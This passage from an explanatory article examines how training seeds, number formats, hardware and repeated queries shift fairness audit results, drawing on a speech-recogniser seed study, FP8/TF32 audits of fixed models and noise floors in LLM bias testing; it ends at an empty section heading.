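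The broader finding that a seed can matter as much as a deliberate choice has held up better. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compared image classifiers and found that changing the seed affected group gaps more than changing the training settings did. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained networks for 186 combinations of model and task, with 100 seeds each. Overall performance often did not follow a bell curve and included extreme outliers, particularly in forecasting. For image classifiers, average performance did not predict how much the runs varied. If group gaps behave similarly, an average and standard deviation from five seeds could easily miss the worst runs, although the number of seeds needed depends heavily on the measure.

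### A model with a single optimum

Changing the seed hardly affects some models. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a system that predicts which new students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes. They tried six ways of adjusting its predictions to reduce group gaps, one of which relies on an auxiliary logistic regression. When they retrained that regression with 20 seeds, the results by gender and by residency were identical every time. The results varied only for the 778 test students of unknown age, whose false positive rate moved by half a point.

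Logistic regression behaves this way because its error function is convex, or bowl-shaped. For weights w, people with characteristics xᵢ and predicted probabilities pᵢ, the curvature of the error, with the usual penalty λ on large weights, is

Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ + 2λI.

This is positive in every direction, so the bowl has exactly one lowest point. The seed changes the order in which the software uses the examples, which changes the path down, but every path leads to that point. Small differences between runs can remain because the software stops when it is close enough, and these can change the decision for a person who is almost exactly on the threshold.

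A neural network's error function has many low points. Some are equivalent, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. Others give different predictions. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) notes that separate training runs generally reach different solutions.

The college's result is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. When applied to gender, the adjustment changed no predictions, so those results were the same as the main model's. When applied to residency, it changed 706 predictions in every run, always for international students, because it was set up to favour the smaller group. McConvey and colleagues did not vary the seed of the main model, a collection of decision trees. The convexity argument is the stronger reason to expect a logistic regression to be stable.

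A result can also be stable across seeds and still have a large sampling error. The test data included 42 students of unknown gender. Among those who completed their programmes, the adjusted model correctly predicted success for 67% with every seed, but the bootstrap interval for that figure ran from 44% to 88%.

Logistic regression has a single optimum, but that optimum moves when the training data change. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes a search for fairer versions of several models on the Adult data. The search varied both the seed and the training sample for random forests, but only the training sample for logistic regression. It found logistic regression models whose disparity was lower by 0.017 on held-out data. Rerunning a logistic regression with 20 seeds on the same data mostly checks that the software works, and doesn't show how much the disparity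 varies with the training sample.

### Averaging several networks

One way to deal with unstable networks is to train several and average their predicted probabilities. Ko and colleagues found that this also improved accuracy on the classes where a single network did worst. With 20 networks of one type, accuracy on the ten worst classes in a collection of small images rose from 22% to 28%, and on the ten best from 86% to 87%. Part of the difference between these gains may be regression to the mean, since Ko and colleagues picked the classes by a single model's accuracy. For blond men, a rare group in a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy rose substantially, from 9% to 22%, but was still very poor.

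Studies published in 2025 reached different conclusions about whether averaging networks makes models fairer. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) averaged up to 20 networks and compared accuracy for men and women. On celebrity photographs, accuracy was lower for men. Averaging raised it by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women, narrowing the gap by 0.8 points. On chest X-rays, a single network was less accurate for women, but with enough networks averaged, accuracy became higher for women than for men. The gap was smallest with three networks. For each dataset, the researchers had looked for a mix of men and women in the training data that worked well, so their results show what averaging can achieve more than what it usually does.

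Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, 2024) trained 1,000 networks and averaged their predictions, ten networks at a time. Averaging improved overall performance on all 15 combinations of task and group, but it often widened gaps between groups when those gaps were already large. When the networks predicted age from faces, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 points, but it also widened the gap between men and women by 2.2 points in selection rate and 1.7 points in true positive rate. On some other tasks the gaps narrowed slightly.

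These results are compatible, because averaging helps most where the networks disagree. The worst-served group gains most if the networks disagree most about it, but the gap widens if they disagree most about the better-served group. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this explanation with pictures of clothing. Each input for one group contained the same picture twice, while each input for the other contained two different pictures of the same kind of garment. The networks could rely on either picture for the second group, so they disagreed more, and averaging helped only that group.

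The effect on fairness also depends on the measure used. In the age task, averaging raised the true positive rate for men and lowered the false positive rate for women. Neither group's errors increased, but the gap in selection rates widened because the averaged model placed fewer women in the target class.

Averaging may still make a gap more predictable. Over five repetitions with fresh sets of networks, the changes that averaging caused had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points. A predictable gap is easier to correct, and Schweighofer and colleagues corrected it by setting a separate decision threshold for each group. In the age task, this brought the gap back to the level of an average single network without losing accuracy. The method requires data on each person's group, which a developer may not be able or allowed to record.

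### Choosing the fairest run

Instead of averaging the networks, a developer could keep the one with the smallest gap. US discrimination law can make a firm liable if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative that serves its purposes equally well. A different seed might produce such an alternative at little cost, but a firm can't retrain indefinitely. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose a stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. After training each model, the firm calculates an upper limit on how much one more would be expected to reduce the gap, and it stops when that reduction would be worth less than the cost of training. On credit and housing data, the true expected gain from one more model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten.

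The chosen model's measured gap is usually smaller than its true gap, because the search favors models whose gaps happen to look small on the test set. Suppose 60 models all have a true gap of 8 points, and their measured gaps scatter independently around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap would be about 3.4 points on average, even though no model was fairer than the others. Hays and colleagues account for this by distinguishing each model's true gap from its measured one. A simpler safeguard is to test the chosen model on people whose data played no part in the search.

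## A speech recogniser trained with six seeds: seed effects against a design change

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, compared nine recognisers and concluded that gaps between accents depended more on how strongly a system compresses the audio than on the size of its language model. But the nine systems also differed in their other components and their training data. In a September 2026 follow-up, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala and colleagues therefore changed only the compression in one system and compared the effect with the effect of changing the seed.

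### One recogniser, five compression factors, six seeds

The system is IBM's Granite-Speech-2B, which Saon, Dekel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Granite-speech*. An encoder converts each second of sound into 50 lists of numbers, called frames. A projector condenses the frames into fewer units, called audio tokens, and a language model with about two billion weights turns the tokens into text. The released projector converts each window of 15 frames into three tokens, a compression factor of 5. Ten seconds of speech fill 34 windows, the last only partly, and become 102 tokens.

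Ginjala and colleagues tested factors of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Ten seconds of speech becomes 168 tokens at a factor of 3 and 63 at a factor of 8. Fewer tokens give the language model less acoustic detail, which should reduce accuracy most for the speakers it already transcribes least accurately. The number of trainable weights is the same at every factor.

Every run started from the released projector and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the language model. Each run made one pass through 460 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. Because the starting weights were the same, the seed could affect training only through data order and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. There were 14 runs: six seeds at factor 5, three of those seeds at each of factors 3 and 8, and one at each of factors 4 and 6. The released projector had been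 trained to process 15 frames at a time, so it first had to adjust at the other factors, and the measured effect of compression may partly reflect that adjustment.

The first test set, Common Voice, has 16,398 recordings of volunteers reading sentences. The second, Fair-Speech, has about 26,500 voice commands from 593 paid speakers in the United States, who reported their own ethnicity, gender, age, first language and income level. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), who collected the Fair-Speech recordings, report in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* that the speakers made up their own commands in response to broad prompts. The groups may therefore differ in what they said as well as in how they sounded. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* instead describes these speakers as all reading the same sentences.

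### Word error rate and the normalized gap

The word error rate compares a transcript with what the speaker actually said:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words spoken.

If someone says "call my sister tonight" and the transcript reads "call sister to night", "my" is missing, "to" is wrong and "night" is extra. That makes three errors in four spoken words, an error rate of 75%. Extra words can raise the rate above 100%.

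With several groups, Ginjala and colleagues measure the gap between the worst-served and the best-served group. They report it in two ways:

normalized gap = (highest group WER − lowest group WER) / overall WER,

max/min ratio = highest group WER / lowest group WER.

Both are relative measures, and a more accurate system can do worse on them. In the earlier comparison, one recent recogniser had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers, 2.8% for white speakers and 4.7% overall, which gives a normalized gap of 1.2. An older one was far worse for Black speakers, with an error rate of 41.6%, but its normalized gap was only about 0.5 because it did badly with everyone.

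### Dividing the variation between seed and compression

The main analysis uses nine of the runs, which combine compression factors 3, 5 and 8 with three seeds. The normalized gaps below are invented to illustrate the analysis.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Factor 5 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Factor 8 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
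| Average | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.10 |

The total variation, the sum of the squared differences between the nine gaps and their average of 1.10, is 0.265. The seed's part, calculated from the column averages, is 3 × (0.20² + 0² + 0.20²) = 0.24, or 91% of the total. Compression's part, calculated from the row averages, is 3 × (0.05² + 0² + 0.05²) = 0.015, or 6%. The remaining 0.01, or 4%, is variation that the row and column averages don't explain.

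A large seed share therefore means that the same seed tended to produce a large or a small gap at all three compression factors, not just that the runs differ. If neither seed nor compression had any effect, each would still have a share of about 25% on average, because each accounts for two of the eight independent differences among nine runs.

The actual shares at 460 hours were as follows.

| Groups and measure | Compression | Seed | Remainder |
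|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 8.3% | 85.3% | 6.4% |
| Ethnicity, max/min ratio | 40.6% | 53.2% | 6.2% |
| Accent, normalized gap | 1.1% | 91.0% | 7.9% |
| First language, max/min ratio | 15.4% | 59.1% | 25.5% |
| Income level, max/min ratio | 28.0% | 46.3% | 25.7% |
| Gender, normalized gap | 87.5% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Age, normalized gap | 90.8% | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The seed matters more than compression for ethnicity and accent, but less for gender and age. Raising the compression factor from 3 to 8 moved the gender and age ratios in opposite directions, so stronger compression did not consistently make the system less fair. The gender and age gaps are also hard to interpret. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested three other recognisers on Fair-Speech and found that both gaps largely disappeared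 among speakers who were alike in every other recorded respect. Gender and ethnicity are correlated in that dataset, for example, because men are overrepresented among the Black speakers.

The result for ethnicity depends on the measure, since the seed's share is 85% with the normalized gap but 53% with the ratio. Ginjala and colleagues chose the normalized gap before seeing any results, but would have kept it as their main measure only if the seed's standard deviation was at least 1.5 times that of compression. A result in favour of compression therefore could not have become the headline. The seed's standard deviation was larger than compression's in 23 of 30 combinations of grouping and measure, a broader count that is less exposed to this problem.

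The statistical test is also weaker than it looks. Ginjala and colleagues shuffled the seed labels within each compression factor 10,000 times to see how often chance would give the seed so large a share, and report a p-value of 0.009. With nine runs, the p-value cannot be below 0.028. There are only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to shuffle the labels, and at least six of them must give the same seed share as the real data, because renaming the seeds throughout the table doesn't change the share. The published figure may come from a larger grid of 12 runs, or from rounding errors that made equal shares look unequal. A p-value of 0.028 would still be fair, but not strong, evidence for a single measure.

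The analysis also has only one run per combination. Only repeated runs could show whether the remainder for ethnicity arises because some data orders suit some compression factors or is noise that would change from one repeat to the next. The shares are specific to these three seeds and three compression factors. A wider range of compression would probably have given compression a larger share.

### Training variance and sampling variance side by side

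At factor 5, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, spanned 4.68 points across the six seeds, which reflects training variance. The 95% bootstrap interval for a single run, which is supposed to reflect evaluation sampling variance, was 1.76 points wide.

The two widths are not quite comparable, because six draws from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while a 95% interval spans 3.9. Converted to standard deviations, they are roughly 1.8 and 0.45 points, a fourfold difference.

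But the bootstrap interval is probably too narrow, because it treats all 7,807 recordings of Black speakers as independent when they come from only 180 people. Herron and colleagues point out that recordings of one person tend to resemble each other, so the number of speakers limits precision however much each one says. They suggest 15 points as a reasonable standard deviation between speakers. With 180 speakers, that would give a standard error of 15/√180, or 1.1 points, and an interval about 4.4 points wide, almost as wide as the span across seeds. Training variance would still be larger, but not by a factor of four.

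The usual remedy is to resample whole speakers, or at least blocks of recordings, as *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) proposes. Ginjala and colleagues write that they could not do this on Fair-Speech because it provides no speaker identifiers, but Herron and colleagues averaged errors by speaker on the same dataset.

The accent data allow a cleaner comparison. The original Common Voice test set had only 2,333 recordings with an accent label, and one accent had only 51. Ginjala and colleagues built a larger set of 8,998 recordings from 6,048 speakers, with about 1,500 recordings per accent. The bootstrap interval for the max/min ratio became nine times narrower, mainly because the smallest group was much larger. The standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.22, so test-set noise was not the main source of the variation between seeds.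 Resampling whole speakers changed the intervals by only a few percent, since most people contributed one or two recordings.

### The same group last, by a varying margin

Which ethnic group was served worst varied much less than the size of the gap. Black speakers were the worst-served group at every compression factor and in all nine systems of the earlier comparison. Veliche and colleagues found one exception among four models, where the error rate was 5.1% for Hispanic speakers and 4.9% for Black speakers. After they adjusted for differences between individual speakers, Black speakers again fared worse than Hispanic speakers.

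These results all come from the same 180 Black speakers, so agreement between systems is not evidence that the ranking would hold for other speakers. However, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* cites a 2020 study, based on interviews instead of voice commands, in which five commercial systems made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. The claim that this recogniser serves Black speakers worst is therefore well supported, but showing that one version has a smaller ethnic gap than another requires more than one run of each.

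### Failed runs, accuracy and dropout

None of the six runs looked faulty on audiobook recordings held out from training, where their error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. A developer who tested only on recordings like the training data would have had no reason to prefer any run. On Common Voice, however, the error rates spanned 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on audiobooks did worst. A larger version of the system, with eight billion weights, showed the same pattern over three seeds, with error rates spanning 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

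However, Saon and colleagues list an earlier release of Common Voice among Granite's training data. The published spread implies an average error rate of roughly 15% or more on Common Voice after the new training, compared with 10% for the released model in the earlier comparison. Training on audiobooks alone seems to have made the system worse at recognising other speech, and the seeds may differ partly because some runs lost more of that ability than others. If so, results could vary less between seeds in a system whose developers keep training it on varied recordings.

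A gap might also vary between seeds only because overall accuracy does. To check this, Ginjala and colleagues removed the part of each gap that overall error could predict. This left 81% of the variance between seeds in the normalized ethnicity gap, but only 4% in the accent ratio. The accent ratio also had a correlation of 0.94 with overall error, so they do not use it as their main result despite its large seed effect. This check may remove too much, because if a run gets worse only at Indian accents, the overall error rate and the accent ratio both rise, and the check would remove a change that affects one group alone.

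They also retrained the recogniser without dropout, using four of the six seeds. The standard deviation of the ethnicity gap fell to 78% of its value with dropout, while the standard deviations of three other measures stayed above 90%. Dropout is therefore not the main source of the spread, which leaves data order as the likely cause, although rounding differences could also contribute.

### How far apart two systems must be

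Suppose a procedure's gap varies between runs with standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and 95% of such differences are smaller than

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ.

Medical researchers call 2.77σ the repeatability coefficient and use it to judge whether two measurements of one patient really differ, as in *The intra- and inter-day repeatability of corneal densitometry measurements*. For the normalized ethnicity gap, σ is 0.108, so the gaps of two systems with one run each must differ by more than 2.77 × 0.108, or 0.30, to count as really different.

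Averaging over n seeds per system reduces the standard error of the difference to σ√(2/n). A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark in 80% of experiments, the true difference d must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting d = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d².

For the ethnicity ratio, σ is 0.278. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 requires 2 × 7.84 × 0.278²/0.5² = 4.85 seeds per system, which rounds up to five. For the accent ratio, σ is 1.219, and the same calculation gives 94 seeds per system.

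| Measure | σ | Smallest convincing difference between single runs | Seeds per system for a true difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Ethnicity, max/min ratio | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Gender, max/min ratio | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Accent, max/min ratio | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 |

The two rules have different purposes. If the true difference in the normalized gap were exactly 0.30, comparing one run of each system would show a difference above 0.30 only half the time. Detecting this true difference in 80% of experiments would take at least two seeds per system.

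The larger problem is that σ is estimated from only six runs. *Confidence Intervals Part 4* gives the standard formula for the limits on σ² as (n−1)s²/χ², where s is the observed standard deviation. For six runs, the two χ² values in the *Chi-Square Distribution Table* are 12.8 and 0.83. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the true σ could therefore be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.4 times the estimate. The threshold of 0.30 could then lie between 0.18 and 0.72, the five seeds could be 2 to 28, and the 94 seeds could be roughly 30 to 540. Ginjala and colleagues call their figures accurate only to an order of magnitude, and read the 94 as "more than anyone will train".

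Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show that small pilots underestimate the standard deviation on average, so researchers tend to plan too few seeds. In one example, an unlucky estimate from five runs would lead researchers to use 7 seeds when they need 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, while *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten. Colas and colleagues also compared five runs of an algorithm with five more runs of the same algorithm and got a significant difference on a standard test.

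Some tests cannot reach significance with so few seeds. *Seeds Before Objectives* (Batra, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained recognisers for Garhwali, a language of the Indian Himalaya, with five seeds per method. Standard training beat a modified method at every seed, but the lowest p-value the study's rank-based test can give with five pairs is 0.0625. The modified method's best run had an error rate of 46.8%, slightly below the standard method's average of 47.0%, so a researcher with only that run could have reported an improvement. The study did not break the errors down by group.

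More seeds also cannot make up for too few test speakers, just as a million models could not make up for the small German Credit dataset. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) reports a similar limit for software agents that navigate maps. With 64 test maps, the differences between maps alone made a precision of 5 points impossible for one type of agent, however many seeds the researchers trained.

### A weaker effect with more varied data

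Ginjala and colleagues repeated all 14 runs with 960 hours of audiobooks, adding 500 hours of more difficult recordings. The seed outweighed compression in 6 of the 30 combinations, down from 23. For the normalized ethnicity gap, the ratio of the two standard deviations fell from 2.82 to 1.08. The number of seeds needed to detect a difference of 0.5 in the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one. The 85% share is therefore specific to 460 hours of clean audiobook speech, and a developer with other data would have to measure the spread again.

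The amount of data alone does not seem to explain the change. The spread between seeds grew by more than a third when the clean recordings increased from 100 to 460 hours, and it also grew when the 460-hour runs made three passes through the data instead of one. This would fit the idea that narrow training makes the system forget and that varied recordings limit the forgetting. A separate experiment that varied the mix of recordings but not their number was too small to show whether this is right.

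All the runs use one family of models, English speech and far less data than a commercial developer would have. They also adapt a model that has already been trained. The seed might matter more when training from scratch, because the starting weights would also be random.

Compression explained almost none of the variation in the normalized accent gap at 460 hours, and at 960 hours the seed still accounted for 71% of the variation in accent gaps. These results don't support the earlier conclusion that compression drives accent fairness, although differences between whole systems could still matter. That conclusion was already fragile, because only five of the 36 pairs among the nine systems had clearly different accent gaps, even by bootstrap intervals that leave out training variance.

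## Fixed models audited twice: arithmetic, hardware and repeated queries

An audit's results can also change when nobody retrains the model. Zhang and Chu kept the trained model, the records, the decision threshold and the audit code fixed, and changed only how computers calculated the scores. The records came from four public datasets covering Californians' incomes, their employment status, mortgage applications, and hospital stays of patients with diabetes. Zhang and Chu scored them with three conventional types of model and a language model with 4 billion weights, on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. They later added a language model with 24 billion weights. Each language model received each record as text, and the score came from the probabilities it assigned to two possible answers, such as "approve" and "deny".

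The changes fell into two tiers. In the first, the stored weights stayed identical and only the arithmetic differed. For example, NVIDIA chips can multiply faster in TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to about three significant digits, while standard FP32 keeps about seven. Some software switches TF32 on by default, so developers may not know which format they are using. The second tier consisted of formats that companies often use to run finished models at lower cost, such as FP8, which uses 8 bits per number. Switching to one of these can also round the weights or involve different software, so the second tier does not isolate the effect of arithmetic.

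### When rounding can change a decision

A decision can change only if the score lies within the numerical error of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and rounding lowers scores by 0.0004, a person with a score of 0.5003 drops below it, but a person with 0.52 does not. In the 24-billion-weight model, every decision that TF32 changed had a score within 0.0007 of the threshold. FP8 produced larger errors and changed some decisions with scores 0.24 from the threshold.

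A verdict can change only if the gap is also close to the audit's limit. The larger model's employment audit covered 20,000 people, so one changed decision moves the selection rate for men or women by about 0.01 points. TF32 changed 13 decisions, which could move the gap by at most 0.13 points. The gap was 0.67 points above the limit, so TF32 could not have changed that verdict.

Apple's default arithmetic cuts off digits instead of rounding them, so its errors can all go in the same direction instead of cancelling out. With a small neural network on the employment data, these errors moved 31 people above the threshold, 27 men and 4 women, and nobody below it. The people just below the threshold had included almost as many women as men. The 31 changed decisions, out of 75,763 people, were too few to change a verdict.

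### Different people, same verdicts

The table shows how many decisions changed on one type of NVIDIA chip, compared with a high-precision reference.

| Format | 4-billion-weight model, 204,204 decisions | 24-billion-weight model, 89,133 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 | used as the reference |
| TF32 | 41 | 23 |
| BF16, a 16-bit format | 586 | 580 |
| FP8 | 3,654 | 3,059 |

The set of people TF32 affected depended on the chip. For the smaller model, TF32 changed 41 decisions on one NVIDIA chip and 39 on another, but only 22 decisions changed on both. About 14 would have matched by chance among people equally close to the threshold. Someone near the threshold could therefore be selected on one chip and rejected on the other.

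Changing only the arithmetic altered none of the 312 verdicts that Zhang and Chu had planned to check. These included whether a gap stayed within 5 points, whether it was statistically significant, and whether it met the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline. When they later weighted the data to represent California's population, one gap of 4.999 points became 5.01 on one chip and 5.03 on another, which turned a pass into a fail. The gap had a standard error of 0.62 points, so a different sample could easily have reversed the verdict too.

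Many bedside risk scores avoid this problem because they add small whole numbers, which computers can do exactly even in 16-bit formats. Models that calculate continuous scores lack this protection. Under FP8, 822 of the smaller model's 19,938 decisions about hospital readmission changed. Even if a hospital always flagged the top 10% of scores, 232 stays would drop off the list and 232 others would replace them. The model was barely better than chance at predicting readmission, so these counts measure how sensitive its ranking was, not how many patients would be harmed.

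### A failed audit that became a pass

The clearest change in a pass or fail result came from running the larger model in FP8 instead of FP32. The model predicted who was employed, and Zhang and Chu compared men with women on two measures, each with a limit of 5 points. These were the gap in selection rates and equalized odds, which is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The model selected 45% of people and failed on both measures in FP32, but selected 54% and passed on both in FP8.

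| Measure and comparison | FP32 | FP8 | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, same threshold | 5.67 | 4.17 | −2.4 to −0.6 |
| Selection rate, same number selected | 5.67 | 5.41 | −0.9 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate, population weights | 5.50 | 4.78 | −1.8 to 0.4 |
| Equalized odds, same threshold | 5.15 | 3.94 | −2.7 to 0.2 |
| Equalized odds, same number selected | 5.15 | 4.81 | −1.5 to 0.9 |
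| Equalized odds, population weights | 3.53 | 2.71 | −2.7 to 1.1 |

FP8 raised most people's scores, which had much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Of the 2,156 decisions that changed, 2,044 were new selections. When Zhang and Chu set a threshold for each format so that both selected the same number of people, the selection-rate gap in FP8 was 5.41 points and the model failed on that measure again. The pass on selection rates therefore came mainly from selecting more people and is not evidence that FP8 is fairer. A developer who switches formats should probably reset the threshold before repeating the audit.

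An auditor could have used sampling uncertainty to see that these verdicts might change. At the thresholds Zhang and Chu fixed before scoring the test records, every pass-or-fail verdict that changed had a 95% sampling interval containing the limit. For the smaller language model and two of the conventional models, the lower-precision formats changed 6 of the 17 verdicts with such an interval and none of the other 43. For the larger language model, they changed 2 of the 5 verdicts with such an interval and none of the other 15. Three of the six changes for the smaller and conventional models depended on a category for joint mortgage applications, which is not a group of people in the usual sense.

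This pattern is not a general rule. The first split was exploratory, and the 17 verdicts nearest the limit also included all six changes, so distance from the limit identified them just as well. Zhang and Chu also found an exception at another threshold. The smaller model had selected only 0.1% of people in the employment data, so they lowered its threshold until it selected about 46%. FP8 then cut the equalized-odds gap from 7.4 to 4.6 points, below the original gap's sampling interval of 6.5 to 8.1. This can happen because a sampling interval covers variation between samples of people, not the effect of changing the number format.

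### Compared with a new seed

Zhang and Chu also retrained the small neural network with a new seed. The new seed changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of decisions, depending on the dataset, while different arithmetic changed at most 0.04%. Gaps moved by up to 5.9 points with the new seed and by no more than 0.2 points with different arithmetic. These results fit the earlier evidence that neural networks vary considerably between training runs.

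The new seed changed 6 of the network's 60 verdicts, but none of those 6 was a pass or fail against the 5-point limit. It also changed 7 of the 24 rankings in each of two sets. These rankings ordered model types by accuracy or gap size, so they don't show whether the order of the groups changed.

The lower-precision formats changed 5 of the same 60 verdicts, and retraining with one new seed changed 6. The 5 is a combined total from seven configurations, so the similar counts don't show that changing the format is almost as disruptive as retraining. One seed is also too few to show how many verdicts retraining usually changes.

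Changing hardware has a smaller effect than retraining, but it can matter more to an auditor. A retrained network is a new model and needs a new audit, whereas a company may move an audited model to other hardware without telling anyone.

### The audit stability protocol

Zhang and Chu propose a protocol for recording how far an audit depends on the way the model runs. They call each way of running it an execution contract, which specifies the number formats, software, hardware and other settings. The protocol has six steps:

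1. Before scoring anyone, the auditor lists the permitted configurations, adds high-precision references, and fixes the groups, weights and tests.
2. The auditor checks that each run really uses the declared settings, for example by computing a product whose exact value is known.
3. The model scores the same people at least twice in every configuration.
4. The auditor counts the changed decisions and records the lowest and highest value of each gap. This range is the stability interval.
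5. The auditor classifies each verdict as numerically robust if it is the same in every run, and as settled if the sampling interval excludes the limit.
6. If a verdict depends on the configuration, the auditor either audits the one in use or narrows the list.

The larger model's selection-rate gap for employment had a stability interval of about 4.2 to 5.7 points and a sampling interval of 4.3 to 7.0 points. Both intervals contain the 5-point threshold, so the verdict was neither robust nor settled.

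The auditor draws up the list of configurations because a company could otherwise pick one in which its model passes. The stability interval covers only the listed configurations. Record-keeping is also demanding, and Zhang and Chu's records did not meet their own standard because they omitted the versions of some low-level software. Cost seems a smaller obstacle. At the prices they give, scoring 20,000 people with the larger model in FP32 would cost about $8, not counting the time needed to load it.

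### Identical requests to language models

Outside auditors often reach a language model only through a company's online service, where they cannot check most of these settings. The model may also give different answers to the same request, because it normally picks each word at random, according to probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word. Even then, answers from an online service can vary, partly because the service processes requests in changing batches and the batch affects how numbers are rounded.

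Variation between identical runs matters for audits that change a patient's described race or sex and count how often the decision changes. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often decisions change when the description stays the same. The researchers gave 16 invented cases to a clinical agent, a language model that works through triage, tests and prescriptions, and ran each case ten times. Pairs of identical runs disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. At temperature zero, three of four models on the researchers' own hardware gave the same decisions in every run, but an online model's decisions still varied. Taking the majority of five answers removed only 39% of the main model's disagreement.

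Comparing an audit's rate of changed decisions with this noise floor can miss a real effect. Suppose the agent prescribes an opioid to a patient with probability p. Two identical requests then give different answers with probability 2p(1−p). If another description of the patient changes the probability by δ, the expected rate of changed decisions is

average of the two descriptions' own noise floors + δ².

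Suppose the agent prescribes the drug to 50% of patients described as white and 60% of those described as black. The noise floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, so the expected rate is 49% + 1%, or 50%. This equals the noise floor for white patients, so an auditor who compared the rate with that floor alone would see no effect.

Counting the changes by direction does show the difference. In 30% of pairs only the black patient receives the drug, and in 20% only the white patient does. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a paired test that compares these two counts. A later audit of pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), compares each patient with a white man who has the same medical details, and uses the same seed for both. It reports the noise floor and the minimum detectable effect beside its estimates.

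### A noise floor for six groups

A noise floor also has to match the number of groups being compared. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested models that screen job applicants, judge loan applications and triage patients. Each case came in six versions that differed only in a name suggesting a white, black or Hispanic man or woman. For each case, they calculated the difference between the highest and lowest of the six scores.

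In an earlier version of the study, the researchers compared this spread between the highest and lowest scores of the six name groups with the difference between the scores from two identical requests. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two scores differ by 1.13σ on average, while six have an average spread of 2.53σ. The ratio is therefore 2.25 even when the names have no effect, so nearly all of the apparent bias was an artefact. The same problem affects any comparison of a best-to-worst gap with a two-run difference, and the ratio produced by noise alone is 1.5 for three groups and 2.7 for ten.

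The corrected version uses 7,909 decisions from four models. Morla and colleagues sent each request two or three times and used the differences between identical requests to simulate the spread of six scores under noise alone. They then divided the observed spread by this simulated spread, or noise floor, for 34 combinations of model, task and instructions. In the 23 combinations with a stable noise floor, the ratios ranged from 0.68 to 2.40, with a median of 0.88. In most of the others, the model repeated its scores almost exactly, so dividing by a noise floor close to zero gave meaningless values, including a ratio of 17.

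Most spreads were therefore no larger than noise would produce. If the simulated noise were accurate, an unbiased model would have a ratio of about 1, and bias would only raise it. But eleven ratios were reliably below 1, so the method probably overstates the noise in some cases and could miss modest bias.

A second test detected small differences that the ratio did not. Morla and colleagues shuffled the group labels within each case many times and checked whether the real group averages differed more than the shuffled ones. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a difference in four hiring combinations. In all four, white men's names had the lowest average, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. These four combinations had ratios between 0.79 and 0.99, because a small consistent shift barely widens the spread within one case. Two other combinations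 had spreads clearly above the noise floor but no consistent order of groups.

There is limited evidence that this group ranking is stable. White men's names came last both among the original 12 job applicants and among 12 new ones. Morla and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.028, which is 1/6 × 1/6. That would be right if they had predicted beforehand that white men would come last. Without that prediction, the relevant figure is the chance that the same group, whichever it is, comes last in both sets, which is 1/6, or 17%.

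### Nine hiring effects over three seeds

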